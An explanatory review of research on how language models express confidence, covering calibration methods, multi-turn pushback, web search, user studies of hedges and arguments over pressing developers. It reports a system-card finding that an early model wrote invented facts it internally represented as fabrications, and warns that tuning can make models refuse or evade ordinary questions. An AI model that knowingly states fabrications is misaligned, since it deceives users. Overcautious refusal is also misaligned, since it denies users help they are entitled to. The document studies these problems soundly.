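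The human test was easier than reading an ordinary reply because many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for misreading, as Band and colleagues acknowledge. Calibration in their sense also depends on the reader, so a text can be calibrated for someone who takes "probably" to mean 60% but miscalibrated for someone who takes it to mean 90%. The reward for each paragraph depended on one question, so training did not directly reward accurate confidence about the paragraph's other claims.

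To see whether those other claims were calibrated too, the researchers asked for biographies of 500 people, a task the model had never trained on. Claude 2 split the text into claims, removed the subjective ones, and checked the rest against Wikipedia. The calibrated model again had a lower ECE, and a larger share of its claims were correct. Band and colleagues note that their models made more claims that were true but less precise, which explains part of the gain in accuracy.

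One of their examples shows why such text is hard to grade. In a paragraph about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model wrote that it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African. The sentence rightly expresses doubt, but it also suggests two wrong answers. The same paragraph expresses certainty that Byrne had a profound impact on Formula 1, a claim no checker is likely to mark wrong.

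### A number after every sentence

LoVeC, a method by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, has the model write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A program can read these scores more easily than hedges and could hide every sentence scored below 7. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on WildHallu, a collection of 7,919 topics that people had raised with chatbots. They kept a tenth of the topics for testing and also tested on biographies and on PopQA, which covers topics such as cities, films and companies.

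They tried two kinds of training. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, a copy of the model checks each sentence against search results, and the reward rises as the sentence's confidence score gets closer to the verdict. In DPO, the model is shown pairs of identical texts, one with the scores GPT-4o gave after checking the facts and one with random scores, and is trained to prefer the first.

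The table gives Llama's results when every method scored sentences in a fixed text. Calibration error is a version of ECE for sentences that can be partly right. Rank correlation is 1 if sorting the sentences by confidence puts them in order of correctness, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Method | WildHallu, error | WildHallu, rank correlation | Biographies, error | Biographies, rank correlation |
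|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked for scores | 0.060 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.012 |
| Repeated sampling (LUQ) | 0.215 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.152 | 0.511 | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.025 | 0.570 | 0.042 | 0.647 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.050 | 0.604 | 0.073 | 0.656 |

The untrained model looks well calibrated on WildHallu, but its scores barely separate true sentences from false ones. LoVeC has a low error and a useful ranking on both tests, including the biographies, which weren't part of its training.

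LoVeC, however, ranks sentences only slightly better than repeated sampling does. Its main advantages are better calibration and speed. On the WildHallu test, it was about 20 times faster than LUQ, a repeated-sampling method. Rescaling LUQ's scores would probably reduce its calibration error but not its computing time. Combining LoVeC's scores with repeated sampling raised the rank correlation by about five points on average, so the model's written scores leave out some of what repeated sampling detects.

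When the trained models wrote their own text along with the scores, as an assistant would, the error was between 0.04 and 0.11 across the three tests. Length and factual accuracy stayed about the same, so the models did not increase their reward by writing less. These results cover only factual statements, and GPT-4o provided the test verdicts.

The evidence is much thinner for newer models. In the biography test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash, without special training, stated an average confidence of 92% in its supported claims and 83% in its contradicted ones. The AUROC was high, at 0.88, but only five claims were false, and the model gave one of those a confidence of at least 90%. Meyer and colleagues want larger studies with independent graders before developers rely on claim-level confidence to control what an assistant does.

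### When the user pushes back

A conversation adds earlier answers and a user who may disagree with them. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects calibration. They asked three open models short questions from three sets covering trivia, science and web searches. Whatever the answer, they replied with a randomly chosen message designed to persuade the model to change its answer, and continued until it did. They computed the ECE separately for each turn.

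The table averages their results over the three sets of questions. The probe in the last two columns is their own remedy.

| Model | Stated confidence, turn 1 | Stated confidence, turn 2 | Token probability, turn 1 | Token probability, turn 2 | Probe, turn 1 | Probe, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
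| Gemma 2 9B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

After the user challenged an answer once, stated confidence became much less accurate in two of the three models. In Llama, the model examined most closely, far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In about 24% of the conversations where the model's confidence rose after the challenge, as measured by a token score rather than a stated number, the answer had changed from right to wrong.

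This is compatible with the finding in *Not One Belief* that stated confidence changed mainly in one small model, because calibration gets worse whenever accuracy falls and confidence doesn't. The finding that models trust answers in their own turn more than answers from the user may also help explain the pattern, since the user's wrong answer appears in the model's own turn once the model has given in.

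To fix this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small probe to estimate the chance that the current answer is right, using the accuracy of groups of answers with similar confidence at the same turn. Its error stayed below 0.10 at every turn, and it carried over well from trivia to the other two sets. They also used its estimates to guide the model's choice of words, which made its accuracy more stable under pressure but slowed the model down. The probe needs access to the model's internals, and its estimate doesn't appear in the reply, so a developer would still have to turn it into words.

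The scripted user is less informative than a real one. The researchers challenged right and wrong answers alike, so a challenge was no evidence of an error and the model's best policy was to ignore it. Real users sometimes know better. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure of an answer, and users object to 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right is

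(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4

A calibrated assistant should therefore lower its confidence from 80% to 40%, while one that had learned from scripted objections would stay near 80%. The right size of the drop also depends on who objects and on what grounds, which this experiment didn't test.

### Answers built from web search

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, which fills gaps in the model's knowledge but adds uncertainty about the sources. If an assistant reads on a travel site that a small museum closes on Tuesdays, the accuracy of its reply depends on whether the site is right and whether the assistant has understood it. If the site is right 80% of the time and the assistant reads it correctly 95% of the time, the assistant should state about 76% confidence, ignoring errors that cancel out.

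When a second site agrees with the first, how much confidence it adds depends on whether the two found the answer independently. Suppose a museum closes on either Monday or Tuesday, both equally likely beforehand, and two sites that are each right 80% of the time both say Tuesday. If they found out independently, the chance that Tuesday is right is 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. If one copied the other, it is still 80%. The assistant may have no way to tell from the pages whether one site copied the other.

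Repeated sampling doesn't detect this kind of doubt, because an assistant reading the same page will probably give the same closing day every time. Repeating the search as well would help only if it turned up different sources.

Yona and colleagues argue that search makes it more important for a model to know how sure it is, because it has to decide when to search and how far to trust the results. They want tests that mark an agent down for looking up facts it already knows, or for accepting a source that conflicts with its knowledge, even if its final answer is right. They report no measurements of their own. Penalizing an agent for accepting a conflicting source could do harm, because facts such as opening hours can change after a model's training ends, and correcting old information is one of the main reasons to search.

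The grading methods for long answers don't help measure confidence in sources. LoVeC's graders treat Wikipedia articles or the top ten search results as correct, so an assistant that repeated an error from those pages would get full marks. A test of confidence in sources needs evidence from elsewhere. Reading the sources is also a problem. In Sánchez's audit of document search, GPT-5.6 Sol was heavily overconfident even though the truth of the documents was not in question.

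### Which parts of a conversation have a measure

Developers can already score confidence in math answers, in code that comes with tests, and in encyclopedic claims, including those inside long replies. They can nearly do the same for translation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that quality estimation, which predicts how good a translation is without a reference version, could serve as a confidence score, although researchers rarely report it as a property of the translation model. To score confidence in predictions, developers only need to record what the assistant said and wait for the outcome.

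For conversations, a measure exists only for the simplest case, in which each turn has one short answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues exclude replies with several claims from their method, and LoVeC scores single replies. Neither covers a long consultation in which the fifth reply revises some of the claims in the second.

There is no agreed measure for advice such as when to take the tablet, because nobody has settled what counts as a correct answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest grouping sampled replies by meaning as a starting point, but this measures only how much the replies agree. Calibration has no meaning for the question about the father, since there is no verdict of right or wrong to compare with the confidence. Faithfulness could still apply. If the assistant reassures the user in six replies out of ten and wavers in the other four, it could say that it sees the matter both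 ways. However, Yona and colleagues set contested questions aside, and the consistency of an assistant's advice may depend more on its training than on the father's situation.

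## How users read expressions of confidence

Suppose an assistant's answers containing "probably" are right 70% of the time, and it tells two visitors that a museum is "probably" open on Monday. The word fits the assistant's chance of being right as well as any word could, but one visitor takes it to mean a 55% chance and the other 90%.

Whether to go depends on how bad a wasted trip would be. If the trip is worth making at any chance above 60%, the first visitor stays at the hotel and misses out. If it is worth making only above 80%, the second visitor goes when staying would have been wiser. The two readings average 72.5%, so averaging over readers would suggest that people understand the word almost perfectly. Under Band and colleagues' reader-based definition, the word would be miscalibrated for both visitors.

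These visitors are invented, but *When Should I Trust This?* cites earlier research that found people differ widely in what they take phrases such as "very confident" to mean.

### What a percentage measures

A number would give both visitors the same chance, but readers also disagree about what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot that displayed its confidence as a label, as a percentage or in its wording.

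If a reply with 20 claims carried the note "85% confident", some interviewees would take this as an 85% chance that the reply is correct. Others would take it as the share of the reply that is accurate, which implies three false claims somewhere in it. Still others would take it as the share that comes from the cited source, which could itself be wrong. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

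Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. Some found the numbers vague without an explanation of where they came from. Interviews with eight young people can show that these readings exist, but not how common each one is.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident, compared with 77% for legal questions and 59% for everyday ones. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked an answer. They were more likely to search online or look at the chatbot's sources, and only 14 of the 1,000 said they always checked. Confidence ratings that users have to ask for will therefore reach few people, however accurate they become, and most users will see only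 the confidence an assistant states without being asked.

### Labels, percentages, bubbles and sources

In the study's third part, 5,151 US adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong in a way that could matter. One advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots showed no sign of confidence. The rest showed one of these:

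- a label, "high" or "low" confidence
- a percentage, 85% or 30%
- the high or low label in a more noticeable speech bubble
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers marked with high confidence averaged 3.77 and answers marked with low confidence 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The gap was not significantly larger for percentages than for the other forms, although anyone who took 85% and 30% at face value would have rated the two answers very differently. Participants also rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63.

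Of the indicators, plain labels earned the most trust and percentages the least, but the gap was small, and the bubble did no better than the plain label. Ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no indicator.

People trusted labels more than percentages, but choosing labels for that reason would be a mistake. The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so trusting a "high confidence" label was no wiser than ignoring it. The experiment can show whether people react to a confidence indicator, but not whether an accurate one would help them.

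The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, trust no longer depended on which indicator people had seen. The indicators could still be useful, because people need them before they know the outcome, and chat users are rarely told whether an answer is right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer turned out right and fell by 1.42 when it turned out wrong. It fell further after high confidence than after low confidence, and the researchers suggest that chatbots should err toward caution. Part of that difference may only reflect that high confidence had raised trust beforehand, leaving it further to fall.

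Each participant saw only one answer, so none could learn how reliable the indicators were. A regular user might come to rely on "low confidence" after seeing several answers with that label turn out to be wrong.

### Words that change people's estimates

Wording had a much stronger effect in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), the study that UC Irvine summarized. The 301 participants saw answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They saw the model's explanation but not its token probabilities.

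When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was about 0.59 to 0.60 for each model, while the models' own token-based confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so very little of the models' usable information about their errors reached the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. That overestimate is probably larger than in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

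In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in stated confidence raised people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be correct, for all three models. Longer explanations also raised these estimates, but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant can therefore seem more reliable just by writing more, even if its hedges stay the same.

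To estimate the effect of accurate hedging, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's token-based confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is the most direct evidence that users can understand accurate confidence when it is put into plain words. But the analysis only selected from existing ratings, and nobody in the study used an assistant that hedged accurately throughout.

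Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also picked an answer themselves, and they were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. The reason is fairly clear. They went along with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, their own answer was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answer they rejected. Stated confidence is most useful to people who have some other way to check an answer, but these participants knew too little about the subjects to do better, and the instructions limited them to their own knowledge and the model's reply.

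Words mattered a lot here but little in the screenshot experiment. One likely reason is that each participant rated 40 answers with varying hedges, so the contrast between "sure" and "not sure" was obvious. Another is that the hedge came first, in the assistant's own voice. The choice of hedge matters as well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

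### The same choice from a person and a machine

People also read confidence into an assistant that expresses none. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had participants watch another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The agent was supposedly either a person or a robot, but the same rules generated its choices and response times either way. Participants rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100, and the average was 54 for the robot and 46 for the person.

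The difference persisted when the researchers called the agent a computer algorithm, and when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population. It was no longer reliable when the task was to name the emotion on a face. The researchers traced the effect to beliefs about ability. Participants watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. When the researchers then made the two equally accurate, people still rated the formerly better one as more confident.

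None of these agents produced any text, so the result may not carry over exactly to chat replies. If it does, a flat statement conveys more certainty from an assistant than from a person, and the assistant would need clearer hedges to convey the same doubt. Participants also saw faster choices as more confident. A chatbot's speed depends on its servers and on how long it reasons, so some users may mistake a quick reply for a confident one.

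An assistant's confidence can also affect how confident users are in themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed raised after they no longer had the system. Feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

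Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI answer is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and let people decline to answer. They chose details that the study's AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

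In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. In a replication, the shares were 44% and 3%. The table shows the three later experiments, in which some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In the last of these, participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

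| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The payment rule is the same as the scoring on AA-Omniscience. In the third experiment, per 100 questions, paid participants without AI gave 27 right and 32 wrong answers and lost 50 cents, while those with AI gave 16 right and 76 wrong and lost six dollars. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

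Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who has found chatbots good at trivia has reason to trust one about a film. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question but often got the others right, so the same trust would often have led to correct answers with a better model. The experiments show how much a confident wrong answer can harm someone who would otherwise have admitted ignorance, but not how often that happens.

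The results also don't show whether hedges would help. IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro, points out that the study didn't test safeguards such as uncertainty labels. The obvious next experiment would add "I'm not sure, but" to the same wrong answers and test whether people go back to saying "I don't know".

### Would users leave an assistant that hedges?

Developers have a commercial reason to be cautious about hedging. If users like decisive answers, an assistant that admits doubt may lose them to one that doesn't. RLHF already rewards a confident style, which is some evidence that users like it.

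Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people rated an AI adviser as more useful when it expressed high confidence, and that low confidence led them to reject correct advice. People also rated the adviser as more useful when its confidence was well calibrated. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two experiments as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can raise trust, satisfaction and task accuracy.

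These reactions come from within a single study, while the commercial worry is about what people do over months, after acting on some answers and finding a few wrong. One interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* said that a wrong answer marked as highly confident would probably make him stop using AI, whereas interviewees found a right answer marked as doubtful confusing but acceptable. What people say they would do is also weak evidence. No developer appears to have published a comparison of how many users keep using a hedging assistant and a decisive one, though any large developer could run one.

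The behavior of released models reflects what developers have chosen, not how users read hedges. Yona and colleagues find that most leading models rarely decline to answer on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. They think developers are often unwilling to lose the correct answers that models would withhold by declining. A model that hedges still gives those answers, so this reluctance is little evidence of whether developers should fear hedges.

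How much hedging users would have to put up with depends on the model's discrimination, meaning how well it separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an assistant is nearly certain of 90 everyday answers in 100 and about 60% sure of the other ten. If it can identify those ten, it hedges only them, and most users will hardly notice. The model that Yona and colleagues simulated, with its weaker discrimination, would have to hedge 59 answers in 100 to meet its error target. An assistant that hedged that often on ordinary questions might well drive people away. So the commercial objection is strong only if the model discriminates poorly, at least on questions it mostly gets right.

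### Marking only the doubtful part

The usual reply to the objection is to hedge only the doubtful date or line of code, as Yona and colleagues suggest.

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and the fourth saw doubtful words shaded in red. None of the three displays reliably improved people's accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made people search the web and open links less, and both kinds of score lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

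One explanation for the effect of shading is that readers treat unshaded words as endorsed. If so, a precise hedge also makes everything around it seem more certain. But the experiment is a poor test of precise hedges, because the shading came from token probabilities, which can flag an unusual phrasing as easily as a doubtful fact. The other scores came from asking the model, so the experiment changed both the source of the score and its position. A hedge in plain words on one doubtful claim might work differently. Earlier studies cited in *When Should I Trust This?* had mixed results. In one, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In another, answers were easier to check when the text was highlighted by how factual it was.

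Readers may also need more help than confidence marks alone provide. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed doubtful in long replies. They picked out single words, whole passages and contradictions between sentences, and were often unsure whether something deserved a highlight. The researchers then built a tool that gathers the doubtful points in a reply, ranks them, explains what is wrong with each and suggests what to do. In a test with 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking, the tool led to more efficient checking with less effort than plain confidence marks did. Unlike most chat users, these people had been assigned to check replies, so the result shows only that a better display helps people who are willing to check.

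### Where better models would help

If a developer could attach the true chance of being right to every claim, many of the confident errors in these experiments would come with a warning. But one museum visitor would still read "probably" as 55% and the other as 90%, and people would still disagree about what "85% confident" measures. Developers could work on these design problems now, for instance by letting readers tap "probably" to see "about seven in ten answers like this are right".

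Users are unlikely to learn by themselves what an assistant means by "probably". If the word stands for 70%, someone who checks ten such answers has more than a 90% chance of finding between five and nine of them correct. That range is too wide to rule out either visitor's reading, and few people check even ten. A developer, however, can grade thousands of answers and publish the result.

It can be sensible to ignore poor hedges, such as the nearly interchangeable phrases that Liu and Cohan found in Gemini 3.1 Pro. People can't learn to use a distinction that the assistant doesn't make, so this part of the problem is technical even though it shows up in users' behavior.

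The Model Spec favors words over percentages, though OpenAI could reverse that choice at any time. Publishing what each word means is difficult because, as Liu and Cohan found, the meaning shifts from one set of questions to another. A note that "probably" means seven in ten could be right for museum opening hours and wrong for drug doses, so a developer would have to work out the figure separately for each subject.

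## Whether it is too early to press developers

A developer can find out what its assistant's "probably" means only by grading thousands of answers. Customers, regulators and researchers can press developers to do work like this. The argument that their pressure comes too early has three premises:

1. No current method gives a chat assistant confidence that is both accurate and faithful across open-ended conversation.
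2. Pressure helps only where a method exists or where pressure would speed up its discovery.
3. Pressure that comes before a method exists produces imitations, such as blanket disclaimers and needless refusals.

The conclusion is that pressing developers now is premature.

Someone could accept all three premises and still favor pressure because they think it would bring a method sooner and that this would be worth some imitation. The argument therefore needs the further claim that pressure wouldn't speed up research much. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of pressure, although asking a developer to publish a test result is very different from asking for an accurate percentage beside every sentence.

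Some researchers at the leading companies want developers to act. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, write in the company's summary of their work that "there is a straightforward fix", which is to penalize confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty. Yona and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, call honest communication of uncertainty "a safety requirement" because output from more capable models will be harder for users to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who work at universities, want the field to treat calibration as "an essential property of every model".

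Several people give some support to part of the argument that it is too early to press developers, though none defends all of it. Yona and colleagues themselves describe faithful uncertainty as currently "an unbridged gap". In November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have put an accuracy warning on every generative AI platform, calling it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). Shane Orlick, president of the AI writing company Jasper, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2023) that hallucinations are "actually an added bonus" for his customers because they suggest new angles for a pitch.

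### Short answers and open conversation

Developers can already do a good deal on short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of such questions. The last column of the table shows the models' scores under the AA-Omniscience scoring rule.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

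The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only two fewer right ones. Its record is still poor, since 26 of its 48 answers were wrong. The models probably differ in both knowledge and caution, so the table can't show how many right answers the newer one held back.

Researchers can also train this caution directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes adding a reward for "I don't know" to RLVR. Raising or lowering that reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. A moderate reward cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But the reward sets only how readily a model declines to answer. Damani and colleagues found that a similar reward barely improved the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, so a developer who wants accurate percentages needs to reward those too.

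Methods exist for short questions with checkable answers, although calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to another. The premise that no method exists is correct for open conversation, where advice has no agreed measure and the hedging phrases current models use barely differ in meaning.

Some of the trouble in open conversation may not need a new method, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the activations at each token into a short English description, on transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. Most of these came from an early version of the model. In one recurring pattern, the activations represented invented facts as fabrications while the model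 was writing them.

These transcripts bear on the claim by Yona and colleagues that a model can't learn to report an error it does not represent. Here the model did represent the error and wrote the invented fact anyway. The tool's descriptions may be wrong, so the finding only suggests that such cases exist. It doesn't show how common they are, because flagged transcripts are not a representative sample and Anthropic doesn't say how often the pattern occurred. Where such cases do occur, a developer can work on them by rewarding the model for reporting errors it already represents, without first solving the harder problem of separating all its right answers from its wrong ones.

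Critics can ask developers to reduce the confident errors they already know how to find, even though no method delivers accurate and faithful confidence everywhere.

### Missing research or missing adoption

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame the shortfall mainly on a lack of adoption. Six of the nine recent model families they reviewed have openly available models: DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The reports on all nine included results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none included a calibration figure. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023 but did not include one in its later reports.

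The researchers offer the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. One of the nine, Llama 3, dates from 2024. Anthropic published its Opus 5 system card after the review. The card's honesty chapter has five tests, which cover factual errors, contradicting a known belief under pressure, failing to report flawed data, guessing at the syntax of a software command, and careless investigation. The command-syntax test is labeled "overconfidence", but none of the five compares stated confidence with accuracy.

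Measuring calibration would take little work. Most of the tests in developers' reports are multiple-choice, short-answer, math or coding tests, whose answers are already graded right or wrong, as a calibration score requires. For some tests, the developer may also have the model's stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues note that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included a result on Humanity's Last Exam, and the exam's standard procedure collects a confidence with every answer.

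Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that developers leave the figure out by convention, not because it is hard to produce. Another possible reason is that the first developer to publish it would give rivals an unflattering number to quote. Under either explanation, developers are not waiting for more research.

A better objection to reporting now is that the figure depends on how the developer asks the model for its confidence, as the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues showed. A developer could choose a prompt that produces a flattering figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense concede that stated confidence is sensitive to phrasing and that benchmarks have no common format for it, and they ask the field to develop one. Until a common format exists, a published figure needs the exact prompt beside it.

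Researchers also disagree about which figure to publish. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration score, and consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Yona and colleagues recommend moving away from calibration error because averaging over all answers hides how badly a model separates right answers from wrong ones, though they don't think AUROC alone is enough either.

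Developers don't have to wait for this dispute to end, because all of these measures are computed from the same list of confidences and verdicts. If a developer published that list, each side could compute the measure it prefers.

Medicine offers a partial precedent. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes a template for reporting on clinical language models that lists calibration among the things to evaluate. The template requires confidence intervals for the main results, but it only encourages calibration reporting, and only for models that output a probability.

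For open-ended text, research is missing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want it done alongside reporting on simpler tasks, without delaying that reporting. It is harder to say whether pressure would speed up the research. Yona and colleagues point out that developers already have strong incentives to make models more knowledgeable. Admitting doubt has no comparable commercial reward, so without outside pressure developers will probably focus on knowledge.

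AA-Omniscience gives some evidence that a new measure can change what developers do. Within nine months of its launch, Anthropic was using the test's public questions and scoring rule to report factual accuracy. Leading scores also rose a great deal over the year. But models were improving on most tests then, and nobody knows what would have happened without the leaderboard.

The people who run the tests are worth pressing as well as developers. On SimpleQA, the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22 percent of questions right and o4-mini gets 24 percent, so gpt-5-thinking-mini would rank lower on any leaderboard that counts only right answers. A developer that teaches its model to decline to answer may have to accept a lower rank, while a change in the scoring rule applies to all its competitors at once. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum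 and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper published in *Nature* in May 2026, makes the case for changing the rules. The people who run the tests can do so without waiting for any advance in training.

### Disclaimers in place of calibration

In Italy, a demand for caution led chatbot companies to show the same warning for every answer. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) investigated DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind the chatbot service NOVA AI over how they informed users about hallucinations. It closed all three cases in April 2026 without finding an infringement, after the companies made commitments. Permanent disclaimers in Italian now appear below the chat windows. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in technology to reduce hallucinations, while recognizing that current technology can't prevent them entirely.

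A disclaimer that never changes can't help a user decide which answer to check. ChatGPT already displays one, and the New York bill would have required a clear notice that output "may be inaccurate". Its two sponsors introduced the bill after Meta's assistant invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them. The required notice would have appeared under those false allegations and also under a correct summary of the same lawmakers' voting records.

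DeepSeek also committed to a warning that varies with the question. According to a legal note on Mondaq, it will show an additional banner in the conversation when a user asks about sensitive subjects such as law, medicine or money. The banner depends on the subject, regardless of how uncertain the model is about its answer. Suppose 20 questions in 100 are on sensitive subjects, and the assistant gets 80% of those right and 90% of the rest. The banner then appears on four of the 12 wrong answers and 16 of the 88 right ones. Treated as a confidence signal, it has an AUROC of about 0.58, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The banner may still be worthwhile where errors are especially serious, but in this example two thirds of the errors appear without it.

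These cases support the premise that early pressure produces imitation, but neither involved a demand that an assistant's confidence vary with its accuracy. The Italian authority was enforcing rules on consumer information and got the information it asked for, and the New York bill called only for a notice. The cases show that companies will supply a warning when asked for one, but not what they would do if asked for a measured result.

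Training can also overcorrect. Yona and colleagues warn that tuning a model to refuse questions about obscure facts often makes it evasive about well-known ones, or less helpful with reasoning, coding and creative work. Anthropic reports a milder version of this problem in Opus 5, which can disclose its own bad behavior so dramatically that it distracts the user.

The right measures would expose most of this. Suppose two assistants answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. One hedges every answer, and the other hedges 25 of them.

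| | Hedges everything | Hedges 25 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 80 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| AUROC of the hedge | 0.5 | 0.81 |

A regulator who counted only hedged errors would prefer an assistant that hedges everything. The regulator could detect such an assistant by also counting the correct answers it hedged, or by checking the AUROC.

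For abstention, the curve that Yona and colleagues want researchers to publish serves the same purpose. A company can always report fewer errors by making its model decline more often. To show that the model has improved, the company has to show that it keeps more right answers than before at the same error rate. Yona and colleagues also recommend testing common knowledge, coding and creative tasks to measure how much the extra caution hurts performance.

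None of these measures can distinguish a hedge that comes from the model's own uncertainty from one that comes from a rule about rare names. Distinguishing them requires something like the two-copy test described earlier. The difference matters less for a first round of public demands, since a hedge that follows a good rule still helps the user.

### Waiting for better models

Stated confidence becomes more accurate as models improve, so someone who finds these demands too complicated could argue for patience. That argument has some merit, but most of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam came from models answering more questions correctly while stating much the same confidence.

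More accurate models do leave users with fewer errors to catch. The linguist Emily Bender made the main argument against relying on better accuracy in the same 2023 Fortune article. She said that even if developers tune models to be right more often, "they will still have failure modes", probably in obscure cases where a reader is less likely to notice.

Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and a user checks 30% of its answers. Out of 100 answers, the user catches six errors and misses 14. Now suppose the assistant improves to 95%, and the user, reassured, checks only 5% of the answers. The user misses nearly all of the five remaining errors, but is still better off unless each one does about three times as much harm as before. So Bender's point is a good reason to want hedges on the remaining errors, but it only weakly supports the claim that better models leave people worse off.

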